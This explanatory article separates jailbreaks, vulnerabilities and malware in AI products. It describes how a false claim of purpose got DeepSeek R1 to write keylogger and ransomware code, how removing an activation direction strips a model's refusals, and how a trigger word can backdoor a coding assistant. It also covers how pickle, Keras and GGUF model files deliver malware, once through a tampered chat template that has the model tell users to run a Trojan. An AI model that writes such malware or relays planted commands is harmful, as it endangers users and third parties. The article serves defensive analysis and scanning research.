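# Jailbreakable AI Models and Malicious Software: How Security Analysts Tell Them Apart

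## What are a jailbreak, a vulnerability and malware?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model that bypasses its safeguards and produces output its developer wanted it to refuse. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful output, chiefly training that teaches it to refuse and separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. Malware, short for malicious software, is software made or altered to do unauthorised harm when it runs. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can exploit to break a security rule the system should enforce. All three terms appear in assessments of AI products, and people easily confuse them, partly because the same harmful program can be involved in very different events.

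A keylogger is a program that records every key a person presses, including passwords. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write one and it refuses. If the user rewords the request until the chatbot writes the code, the user has jailbroken the chatbot. The keylogger is still only text at this point, and it records nothing until the user turns it into a working program and gets it onto somebody's computer. Any victim would probably be someone who has never used the chatbot.

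Suppose someone downloads a model file, which is used to store and share a model, and opening it installs a keylogger. This is malware. The victim is the person who opened the file, and the attacker is whoever put the code in it. The keylogger steals the victim's passwords whether or not the model works.

Or suppose someone trained an AI coding assistant to insert a keylogger into a project whenever a certain trigger word appears. A programmer uses the assistant and asks for nothing harmful. The model file may contain only numbers and no hidden code. Harm begins when the programmer or a customer runs the finished project.

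An investigator would look for a chat transcript in the chatbot case, for code inside the downloaded file, and, with the coding assistant, for a difference in behaviour with and without the trigger word. Each case also needs a different remedy. The chatbot's developer can strengthen its safeguards, the person who downloaded the file has to clean their computer, and the programmer has to stop using the coding assistant's model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models withstand jailbreaks, separates the hazard, meaning the harmful outcome, from the attack, the mechanism that brings it about. The keylogger is the hazard in all three cases, so an analyst who knows only that a keylogger turned up still has to identify the attack.

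### The parts of an AI product

People often use "the model" to mean an entire product, which has several parts. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model answers. A model file stores them, and in some formats it can also contain code. Loading software reads the file into memory and does the arithmetic. An application, such as a chat page or a coding tool, is built around these parts and usually adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the designer places ahead of whatever the user types. If a company runs all of this on its own machines and users reach it over the internet, the product also includes a hosted service, with accounts, stored conversations and often extra filters. The output returned to the user may be prose, program code or a command for other software.

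A finding about one of these parts is not, by itself, evidence about any other. A tester who jailbreaks a model on a company's website has beaten a combination of weights, system prompt and filters. Someone who downloads the same weights and runs them at home does so without the company's filters, so the model may well be easier to misuse there, but that needs its own test. To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, the version and the access channel. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposed common system for reporting flaws in AI, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and reaches users through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed ask for the model's name and at best provide a free-text box for the rest.

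Likewise, harmful code in a model file is evidence about whoever packaged that copy. The attacker may have taken ordinary weights from elsewhere, and another copy of the same weights may contain no harmful code. A file with no harmful code may still contain weights that an attacker has tampered with. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a US government taxonomy of attacks on AI, that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, which come from software, models or data obtained from others, but that detecting tampered weights requires new methods.

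The software that loads a model can be flawed even when the model's file and weights are harmless. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists bugs in machine-learning software that give an attacker access to the computer as a separate category from altered inputs, tampered models and stolen models. If a company that hosts a model exposes its users' conversations to strangers, the fault is in its servers, and it does not affect someone who runs the same weights on an offline machine. Printing the code of a keylogger does not mean that a chatbot contains one.

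The parts influence each other. If a model's refusal training was poor, the weakness will probably appear in many products that use its weights. But analysts still need to check each product, because its filters may hide the weakness completely.

### The official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of definitions from federal documents, including more than a dozen for *vulnerability*. The most common wording describes a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that could be "exploited or triggered by a threat source". Several definitions also require that the result could violate the system's security policy, and another requires a possible failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

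Those three properties are the traditional goals of computer security. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that only authorized people can change data or the way a system behaves. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. A keylogger is mainly an attack on confidentiality. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes the same three properties in its definition of an attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies them to AI, defining AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

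None of NIST's definitions of a vulnerability requires the system's maker to have intended it. A programmer who forgets to add a password check has created one. Some of the definitions do not require an attacker either, since an accident can trigger the weakness. According to CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, vulnerabilities can arise as early as a system's design and as late as its deployment.

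Intent is central to malware. NIST usually defines malware as software or firmware "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that will harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The international standard ISO/IEC 27032 describes it as "designed with malicious intent", a definition reproduced in the *Malware* entry of IADC's lexicon for the drilling industry. The same entry includes an exception from a US government portal on cybersecurity careers, which defines malware as any software that compromises a system by performing an unauthorised function. Taken literally, that would cover a badly broken update that nobody meant to do harm.

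Sources differ on whose intent counts. Under the ISO wording, it is the designer's. In *What is Malware*, the malware analyst Lenny Zeltser classes a program as malware less for its capabilities than for what an attacker does with it. Keyloggers support his view, since a researcher can run one on her own test machine and harm nobody. The same program becomes spyware, which NIST classes as a type of malicious code, when someone secretly installs it to gather information on people. So the keylogger that the chatbot wrote may well be malware, at the latest when the user plants it on someone else's computer. The chatbot is not malware, because nobody made it for that purpose and its developer tried to prevent the result.

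Malware and vulnerabilities can also overlap. The *vulnerability* entry in the terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a research project on records, covers weaknesses caused by poor design or incomplete debugging and ones that somebody inserts maliciously, for example with a Trojan horse (a harmful program inside an apparently useful one). Because the definition includes both kinds, an analyst who has found a weakness still has to find out how it got there.

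Definitions of a jailbreak share the goal of getting past a model's safeguards but differ on which methods count. Maple and colleagues define it as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards and draw out what the system would normally refuse. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's main user rather than an outsider who has hidden instructions in a web page. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, uses a wider definition in its *LLM Jailbreak* entry, which includes changes to the weights or to the safety mechanisms themselves. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate term, fine-tuning circumvention, for further training that removes a model's refusals. The narrower sense is more useful for sorting cases because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged for the next user, whereas altering the weights creates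 a new version of the model that someone can pass on.

### Four questions

Four questions distinguish a jailbreak from malware more reliably than the labels do. The table gives the answers for a plain jailbreak, in which a user coaxes harmful text out of a chatbot, and for plain malware, such as the keylogger in the downloaded file. The payload is the part of malware that does the harm.

| Question | Plain jailbreak | Plain malware |
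|---|---|---|
| Who has to act for harm to occur? | The user, who must get the output and then do something harmful with it | The attacker, who spreads the program; the victim often only has to open a file |
| Whose wishes does it defy? | Those of the developer or operator, who wanted a refusal | Those of the person whose computer runs it |
| What actually executes? | The model's ordinary arithmetic, which produces text | The payload, on the victim's computer |
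| Did someone build the harmful function in on purpose? | No | Yes |

A jailbreak gives the user something they asked for and the developer objects to, while malware is software that the computer's owner never asked for and may not know about.

When a model's output is only text, any code in it does not run until the user takes the second step of running it. An agent is a model connected to tools it can act with, such as a mailbox or a command line. Its output can be a command that runs at once, without that second step.

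The coding assistant with the trigger word fits neither column. As with malware, someone built in the harmful function on purpose, and it works against the user's wishes. But as in a jailbreak, only the model's arithmetic executes at first, and the keylogger does nothing until someone runs the project. Labeling the assistant "malware" would leave out what it shares with a jailbreak, and labeling it "not malware" would leave out what it shares with malware.

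### Whether a safeguard is a security rule

A jailbreak exploits a weakness, which is nearly enough to meet the loosest definitions of a vulnerability in NIST's glossary. One of them requires only a weakness that can lead to some adverse effect. The stricter definitions require a violation of the system's security policy, so a jailbreak is a vulnerability in that sense only if keeping the safeguard counts as a security rule. "No user may read another user's mail" is clearly a security rule. "The model must not write keyloggers" might be one too, or it might be a rule about content, closer to a publisher's standards for what it will print.

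The traditional security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability give little reason to count a jailbreak as a security problem. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot reads nobody else's data, changes nothing for other users and leaves the service running. Vassilev and colleagues list "misuse enablement", the deliberate circumvention of restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, as a separate attacker's objective alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. They put jailbreaks under misuse, although their glossary describes an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives, which arguably covers a chatbot that answers when its developer wanted a refusal. They still treat circumvention as an attack, which it could hardly be if the restrictions had nothing to do with security.

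*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a broader disagreement behind this. Some researchers think that AI vulnerabilities may be special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data, which puts them outside traditional threat models. Others focus on outcomes, so they consider a command that leaks sensitive data a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. Attacks that steal data easily meet this test, but a plain jailbreak steals none, so it is hard to count as a vulnerability unless harmful output is also one of the outcomes that security exists to prevent.

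Models also break the supposed rule without any attack. Maple and colleagues put a selection of harmful requests to eight models whose weights can be downloaded, and 11.08% of the answers were unsafe. Applying jailbreak techniques to the same requests raised the figure to 18.65%. Since the models gave some unsafe answers without a jailbreak, their safeguards never worked like a password check, which either lets a person in or does not. That makes it harder to say exactly which rule a jailbreak has broken, but a jailbreak can still defeat a safeguard that sometimes fails without one.

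On the other side, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. They want developers to handle them as the software industry does its own vulnerabilities, with open reporting channels and a limited period of secrecy while the developer prepares a fix. They argue that a working jailbreak can help someone develop a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and that a company that learns of one can usually fix it. Both have a stake in this, Barton-Cooper as a researcher who has reported jailbreaks and Gleave as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute make a more cautious comparison. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they think rewards for finding ways round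 safeguards could help as vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software. Their claim is about which procedures work, so a person can accept it and still call a jailbreak a failure of content policy.

Longpre and colleagues avoid the choice by using a broader word, "flaw", for conditions that allow the violation of any explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Companies have to choose because their disclosure policies state which reports they will accept. The maintainers of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier, face a similar decision. Piao and colleagues analysed the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that flaws defined by traditional security goals were in scope 91% of the time and jailbreaking 27% of the time. However, a company may turn jailbreak reports away because they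 are numerous or hard to fix, rather than because of a view on what counts as a vulnerability.

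## What does a jailbreak do, and who can be harmed by it?

A jailbreak works because a model that refuses to write a keylogger usually still has the ability to write one. Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, which includes programming manuals, security research and a lot of source code. They then post-train it on examples of wanted and unwanted answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Post-training makes certain answers much less likely, but it seems to leave most of the model's knowledge in the weights.

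*The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested versions of OLMo-32B that its developers had released from several stages of training. During post-training, the model refused more of the test's sensitive questions about culture, but its accuracy on the ones it still answered did not fall. This fits what the paper calls "gating rather than erasure", although the result cannot show how well the model would have answered the questions it refused. Experiments that switch refusal off provide better evidence.

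As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises an experiment by Arditi and colleagues (2024) on 13 chat models with public weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and treated the difference as a direction. Adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model stop refusing harmful ones while keeping its general abilities. Post-training had probably left the harmful knowledge in the models, because removing a single direction is unlikely to restore knowledge that had been erased.

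Someone using a chat page cannot edit a model's activations directly, but the wording of a prompt changes them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models have one internal signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks weaken only the refusal signal, so the model answers a request that it still represents as harmful. Others disguise the request well enough to weaken the harm signal too. *HARC* (2026) compared three known attacks and found that in two of them, both signals came back strongly after the model had begun its answer, too late to change the response.

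Researchers disagree about how shallow refusal is. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 5% of a model's neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect on its safety behaviour. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes refusal as a "thin control" on top of what pretraining taught, but adds that the triggers for refusal vary between model families. In one model, a reasoned argument could turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such results come from particular models and do not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". Developers may yet find ways to make refusal more deeply trained.

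### Classifiers and public weights

Many hosted products also screen requests or answers with a classifier, a program that only checks whether they look harmful. A prompt can get past a refusal by changing what the model writes and still be stopped by the classifier, or it can get past the classifier and still be refused by the model. For instance, the model might write a whole keylogger, but the classifier might withhold it from the user.

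An analyst who sees only a blocked request may not know which safeguard stopped it. The developer needs to know, because strengthening refusal means changing the model's weights, while a classifier can be changed without altering the model. Maple and colleagues expect products with such filters to resist jailbreaks better than models alone, although their results so far cover only models with public weights. No combination of safeguards is likely to stop every jailbreak. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) quotes a draft international standard, according to which jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely".

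Publishing a model's weights weakens its safeguards more than any clever prompt does. A user who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the company's classifier. With some technical skill, they can also remove the refusals, by editing activations as Arditi and colleagues did or by training the model further, and then they no longer need a jailbreak. The developer cannot close the user's account, read the conversations or recall the copy, and releasing a safer version does not change the old one. A jailbreak test of such a model therefore shows how much resistance a casual user would meet, but reveals little about what a determined user could do.

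### From harmful text to harm

Before keylogger code from a jailbroken model can harm anyone, somebody has to want to use it, judge whether it would work, correct it if it wouldn't, and get it onto a victim's computer. In March 2025, the US cybersecurity company Tenable checked and corrected such code from R1, a model with public weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researcher Nick Miles wrote Tenable's report, according to SC Media's *Researchers use jailbreak to build functional malware via DeepSeek*.

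R1 at first refused to write a keylogger for Windows. According to Tenable's *DeepSeek Deep Dive*, getting round the refusal was "trivial", and a simple claim about the purpose of the request was enough. The resulting code had four errors that stopped it working, including a Windows setting that does not exist. R1 could not fix any of them when asked, so the researchers corrected them by hand. The repaired program recorded each keystroke twice and ran without a visible window, but it still appeared in Task Manager, where Windows lists running programs. The researchers then asked R1 to hide and encrypt the keystroke log. This version had one critical error, another invented setting, and worked once they replaced it.

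The ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key, needed more help. The researchers had to edit every sample by hand before it would compile into a program, and they got only a few to work. Code for hiding a running program also took a lot of manual work. Tenable concluded that R1 can produce the basic structure of malware and that its answers give a beginner a useful collection of techniques and search terms.

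Press accounts made R1 sound more capable than Tenable's report did. CPO Magazine's *New Tenable Report Finds DeepSeek Can Be Jailbroken to Create Malware* reported that only one fatal error kept R1 from hiding the keylogger. In Tenable's account, the single error concerned hiding the log file, which is much easier.

The test does not show how much R1 would help a criminal. The professionals who repaired the code could recognise an invented Windows setting. Tenable did not give R1 to beginners, so its view that they would benefit is an informed judgement. It also did not compare R1 with a web search or with keyloggers already in circulation. The finished program wrote its log to a file on the same computer. A criminal would still have had to install the program on someone else's machine, keep antivirus software from catching it and find a way to collect the file.

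Other output can cause harm in fewer steps. Maple and colleagues judge answers by a standard in which the content itself is the harm in categories such as hate speech, defamation and the disclosure of personal data. A user who obtains a defamatory article only has to publish it to harm the person it describes. If the output encourages suicide or self-harm, the victim may be the user.

### Incident or hazard?

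The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

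The OECD monitor's entry on the Tenable test, *DeepSeek AI Vulnerability Enables Malware Code Generation*, classes it as an incident on the grounds that using R1 "directly led to harm through facilitating malware creation". That label does not fit the OECD's own definition, because the malware came from a researcher's test and neither Tenable nor the entry identifies a victim. The entry's summary more accurately calls the event a "hazard". The best argument for "incident" is that the test might have led to harm "indirectly" if a criminal followed Tenable's example, but the entry gives no evidence that anyone did.

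The OECD uses language models to assign these labels from news articles, and a different model to write each summary, which may explain why the entry is inconsistent. A notice on the entry tells readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official view. Other organisations define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also treats events as incidents if they could have caused harm but did not, and notes that no consensus definition existed by July 2025. Anyone who cites a count of AI incidents should therefore check whether it includes laboratory demonstrations.

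### Attack success rate

Tenable's test shows that jailbreaking R1 was possible, but not how often a jailbreak would work. To estimate that, testers collect harmful requests, rewrite them with one or more attacks, send them to the model and have a person or another model judge which answers are harmful. The attack success rate is the fraction of the judged answers that were rated harmful.

A jailbreak's success rate depends heavily on the requests and on the number of attempts. Suppose that under attack a model gives a harmful answer to any "easy" request 40% of the time and to any "hard" request 5% of the time. A tester who uses 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones should expect 32 + 1 = 33 harmful answers. With 20 easy and 80 hard, the expected number is 8 + 4 = 12. If the tester tries each request ten times and counts any harmful answer as a success, the chance of success is 1 − 0.60¹⁰, or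 about 99%, for an easy request and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for a hard one.

| Requests | One attempt each | Ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easy, 20 hard | 33% | 88% |
| 20 easy, 80 hard | 12% | 52% |

All four figures describe the same model. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts may not be. For example, if a model always refuses a particular request, repeating the request doesn't help.

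An attacker needs only one success, as Goel and colleagues point out, so testing each request only once can make a model look safer than it is. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) criticizes widely used benchmarks for this and recommends publishing a separate success rate for each family of attacks. Cisco sells AI security products, but the arithmetic supports its criticism. Averaging across attacks can also make a model look safer. Goel and colleagues found that a few tactics accounted for most of the successes and that weak ones lowered the average, but a real attacker would drop the weak ones. Instead of a success rate, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.

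### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers, has tried to make the choices behind these rates explicit. In February 2026 it published a classification of single-message attacks, arguing that tests built on informal collections of jailbreaks are hard to reproduce or to justify to an auditor. Maple and colleagues used the classification to choose the attacks for version 1.0 of the benchmark.

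The benchmark began with about 12,000 harmful prompts, which were tried on twelve systems. Each of eleven kinds of harm had a shortlist of 75 prompts, chosen so that at least two systems had answered each prompt unsafely and as many of the others as possible had answered it safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts from each shortlist, for a total of 264. Eight models received every prompt in its plain form and in versions rewritten by the attacks, always as a single message with no follow-up. The benchmark has twelve attacks, but the results cover eleven because the automated judge could not handle one properly.

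The main measure is the resilience gap, the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share with one. It averaged 7.57 percentage points across all eight models, but results varied widely. Attacks based on role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks that disguised or slightly altered the text of a request. With an attack, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for requests about violent crime but fell slightly for sexual content.

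The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three larger models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers, and the results cannot show which. Goel and colleagues found a gap of 19.81 points across 39 models in the benchmark's previous version, but comparing the two versions' results does not show that models have become safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

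The judge is a group of language models that scores answers from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Enablement" measures practical help. An answer with only common knowledge scores 1, and one with specific, usable information that materially increases the user's ability to do harm scores 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that complies and treats the act as acceptable can count as a successful attack even if it contains nothing useful. Studies also set different thresholds for success, and some count any answer that is not a refusal. This is one reason Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published rates.

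The judge passed as safe 16.4% of the answers that humans had labelled harmful, and flagged as harmful 37.9% of those they had labelled safe. If it had flagged safe answers that often throughout the benchmark, the overall unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged safe answers less often in the full test than in the labelled sample, though how much less is unknown. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to compare systems.

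### Is a model that readily writes malware as good as malware?

If a model fulfils every request for malware, someone who wants a keylogger can get one within minutes. The keylogger harms the victim just as much whether it came from a chatbot or a criminal's website. A security team might reasonably conclude that the model is effectively malware and that they should treat it as such.

One reply is that a model can have a high attack success rate and still provide little uplift, meaning little ability beyond what existing tools and information already give an attacker. Keyloggers existed long before chatbots, and a criminal who already had a working one would have gained almost nothing from R1's version, which had four errors. A beginner might have gained more, mainly by learning what to look up. CPO Magazine wrote in its report on the Tenable test that the "instant malware generator" people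 had feared when ChatGPT appeared still did not exist.

The other reply is that the model needs a willing user. Installing R1 to translate letters does not put a keylogger on a company's computers. Deleting an infected file protects the computer's owner, but deleting R1 protects the company only if one of its own staff meant to misuse it. Criminals elsewhere still have their copies, and the company still has to defend against their keyloggers by stopping malicious programs from reaching its machines and running there.

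The argument from uplift weakens as models improve. Models have become much better at programming since March 2025, so R1's mistakes are poor evidence about current ones, including DeepSeek's own. A model that can test and repair its code does the judging and correcting that Tenable's researchers did by hand, and an agent can do some of the work of using the code. The user then needs little more than malicious intent, which many people without technical skill might have. Such a model could do more damage than most individual pieces of malware, and its developer would have good reason to restrict access to it.

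The argument that the user is willing holds up better, because even a more capable chatbot does not put a keylogger on the computer of someone who never asked for one. This argument would not cover an agent that installs software without its user's consent, whether because an outsider planted the instruction or because the agent went beyond its task.

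## How can a model file carry malware, and how is it found?

Opening some kinds of model file runs code, so a model file can install a keylogger that the user never asked for. A model in use is a set of objects in the computer's memory, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. Saving the model turns these objects into a stream of bytes, and loading it rebuilds them. The danger depends on how much of the rebuilding the file controls.

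### Pickle files

Pickle is the standard way to save objects in Python, the programming language most machine-learning developers use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, which a small interpreter inside Python follows in order. The interpreter keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. Most instructions only put numbers, text and lists together. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the instructions that matter for security, which can import a function from any Python library on the computer and then call it. The table compares an ordinary file with one that installs a keylogger.

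| Step | Ordinary model file | File that installs a keylogger |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Fetch a function that rebuilds arrays | Fetch a function that runs system commands |
| Add inputs to the stack | The array's size and numbers | A command that downloads and starts the keylogger |
| Call | The function returns the array | The operating system runs the command |
| Finish | Python returns the model | Python may still return a working model |

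Both files use the same instructions, and the interpreter does not restrict which functions those instructions can call. This lets pickle save almost any Python object but also lets an attacker run almost any program.

The payload usually runs while the model is loading, before anyone can ask the model a question. Refusal training affects only what the model writes, so it cannot stop the payload, and a model that refuses every request for a keylogger can still come in a file that installs one. In some files the payload starts slightly later, when the user's program first calls a function that the pickle file left behind, but it still doesn't depend on the model's answers.

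Many people open pickle files without knowing it, because PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, packs them inside its model files. PyTorch has a safer setting that accepts only arrays and a few simple data types. Qin and colleagues looked at Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and examined 10,023 popular repositories (project folders) created in the year to June 2026. They found pickle files in 929, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

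### Keras Lambda layers and formats without code

Keras is a library for building neural networks from layers, each of which does one step of the calculation. Most layers are standard, but a Lambda layer can hold any Python function, such as one that rescales an image. Saving the model can store the function's compiled code in the file, and that code can run on the computer of anyone who loads it. Keras now has a "safe mode", on by default, that is meant to block such code.

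Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, stores only the weights. The loading program copies them into memory without running any instructions from the file, so an attacker cannot insert a function call. However, users also need code that defines the model's layers, and an attacker may have tampered with that code. Safetensors also does not protect users from harmful behaviour that the model learned in training.

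GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers, holds a model's weights, its settings and a chat template, which determines how an application lays out a conversation for the model. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classed GGUF as safe from code injection. In November 2026, however, a security researcher called Düzgün reported that attackers had used the format to deliver malware. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, they added a Windows Trojan to the end of the file, after the weights, where programs that run GGUF models ignore it. They also changed the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command. If the user ran the command, it extracted the Trojan from the model file and started it. The Trojan recorded keystrokes, stole saved passwords and mined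 cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

Loading the GGUF file ran no code, as Zhao and colleagues' classification implied, and the attackers relied on the user instead. They also spread the attack over time. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the first upload to 14 November and the template change to 26 November. A scanner that checked only the template on upload day would have found nothing wrong.

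### A malicious file or a flawed loader?

A pickle payload doesn't need a vulnerability in Python, because running code is part of how pickle works. Other attacks depend on a mistake in the program that loads the file. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and in Skops, a library for saving another type of model. Each one let an attacker run code of their choice when the file was loaded.

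One of these, CVE-2025-1550, affected the part of a Keras file that lists the model's layers. The list is plain text and contains no code, but it could name an ordinary Python function, including one that runs system commands, and Keras would call that function as a layer, even in safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues concluded that a format's name is a poor guide to its safety, since a text file can be as dangerous as a pickle file if the loader turns the text into function calls.

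When an attacker exploits a flaw like this, analysts have two things to report. The file may be malware, while the flaw in Keras is a vulnerability, and the CVE identifier refers to the flaw, not to any file that exploits it. Installing Keras 3.9 fixes the flaw, but it would not remove a keylogger that was already running. Deleting the file protects one computer without fixing Keras.

It is not always clear whether the loader is at fault. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when it loaded files in an older format. Google's security team declined to fix this and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a "security boundary", since loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the problem, which received a CVE identifier. As with jailbreaks, the dispute was over whether the safeguard counted as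 a security rule.

Users seem to have treated it as one. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models how comfortable they would be loading a shared Keras model. The average answer was 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The sample was small, but it suggests that the name "safe mode" led users to expect more protection than Google's security team was willing to commit to.

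### Static scanning and isolated runs

Static scanners read a file without running it. Most look for the names of functions that the file would import. Some have a list of dangerous functions and flag any file that uses one, while others have a list of permitted functions and flag everything else. This is quick and safe, but a function's name doesn't show what the file will use it for. For example, Python's *getattr* fetches a named part of an object, which could be a layer's settings or a function that runs commands. Zhao and colleagues found it 3,775 times in model files and found no malicious use. An attacker can also choose a function that is missing from the list of dangerous ones, or pack the file in a way the scanner cannot open.

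The alternative is to load the file on an isolated computer, usually a virtual machine with no sensitive data on it, and record what happens. A keylogger has to read keystrokes, however well its author disguised the code. But the payload has to run before analysts can see what it does. One written for Windows does nothing on a Linux machine, and one that waits for a certain date may do nothing during the test. Isolated runs also take longer, which matters to a site with millions of models.

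### Two large searches for malicious models

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran a static scanner called MalHug for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracted suspicious code from each file and traced where its data would go, for instance from a function that reads system information to one that sends data over the internet. Researchers reviewed the results by hand and found 91 malicious models among 705,991, and 9 malicious dataset scripts among 176,386 datasets. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

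Several payloads opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. A script in one dataset stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another sent out a list of the programs running on the computer. Hugging Face's software ran these scripts by default when a user loaded the dataset, though Hugging Face planned to change this. About one in 730 of the 6,578 dataset scripts was malicious, compared with one in 7,800 models.

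*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, November 2026) describes ModelShield, a system that instead runs each model in isolation. ModelShield loads the model, gives it a made-up input such as a random image, and records its system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or use the network. Machine-learning software makes thousands of them in normal use, so ModelShield works out which operation on the model led to each call. It then compares the calls with 195 harmful patterns. One pattern for password theft is reading a file of credentials, connecting to an outside computer and sending data over that connection.

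Ali and Case tested 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Thirty of these ran commands or other programs, 14 made connections of the kind attackers use for remote control, four tampered with the system, one stole information and one tried to gain extra privileges on the computer. Some did more than one of these.

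Hugging Face's scanners had flagged six of the 41 and part of a seventh, and missed the other 34. One they missed was a file presented as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. The model's weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. It opened a reverse shell when loaded. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield caught it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of Ali and Case's report.

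Ali and Case also ran four static scanners on the 41 files, and the scanners each detected between 29% and 93% of them. The results help show what static scanners miss, but they don't show that ModelShield is better, since the 41 include only files that ModelShield caught. Two other tests are fairer. ModelShield missed 37 of 84 files that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, mostly because the payload ran and did nothing harmful. Ali and Case also checked 10,000 of the models with static scanners and reviewed every flag by hand. They found eight malicious files, of which ModelShield had caught five, so the real number among the 145,000 is probably higher than 41.

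### How accurate are the scanners?

In October 2026, Qin and colleagues compared their scanner, DITTO, with three others on 1,051 pickle-based files, 92 of them malicious. DITTO steps through a file's pickle instructions without running the risky ones and records what each imported function would be used for. A language model then classifies whether that use looks like an attack or ordinary rebuilding of the saved objects. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files a scanner flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious files it missed.

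| Scanner | Files it could scan | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling has a low false-negative rate, but this is of little use because it permits so few functions that it flags nearly every ordinary model. ModelScan looks fairly accurate, but the rates exclude files that a scanner could not read, including 218 for ModelScan. Hugging Face uses PickleScan for pickle files. DITTO did best, though it took about four seconds per file, while the others took a quarter of a second or less.

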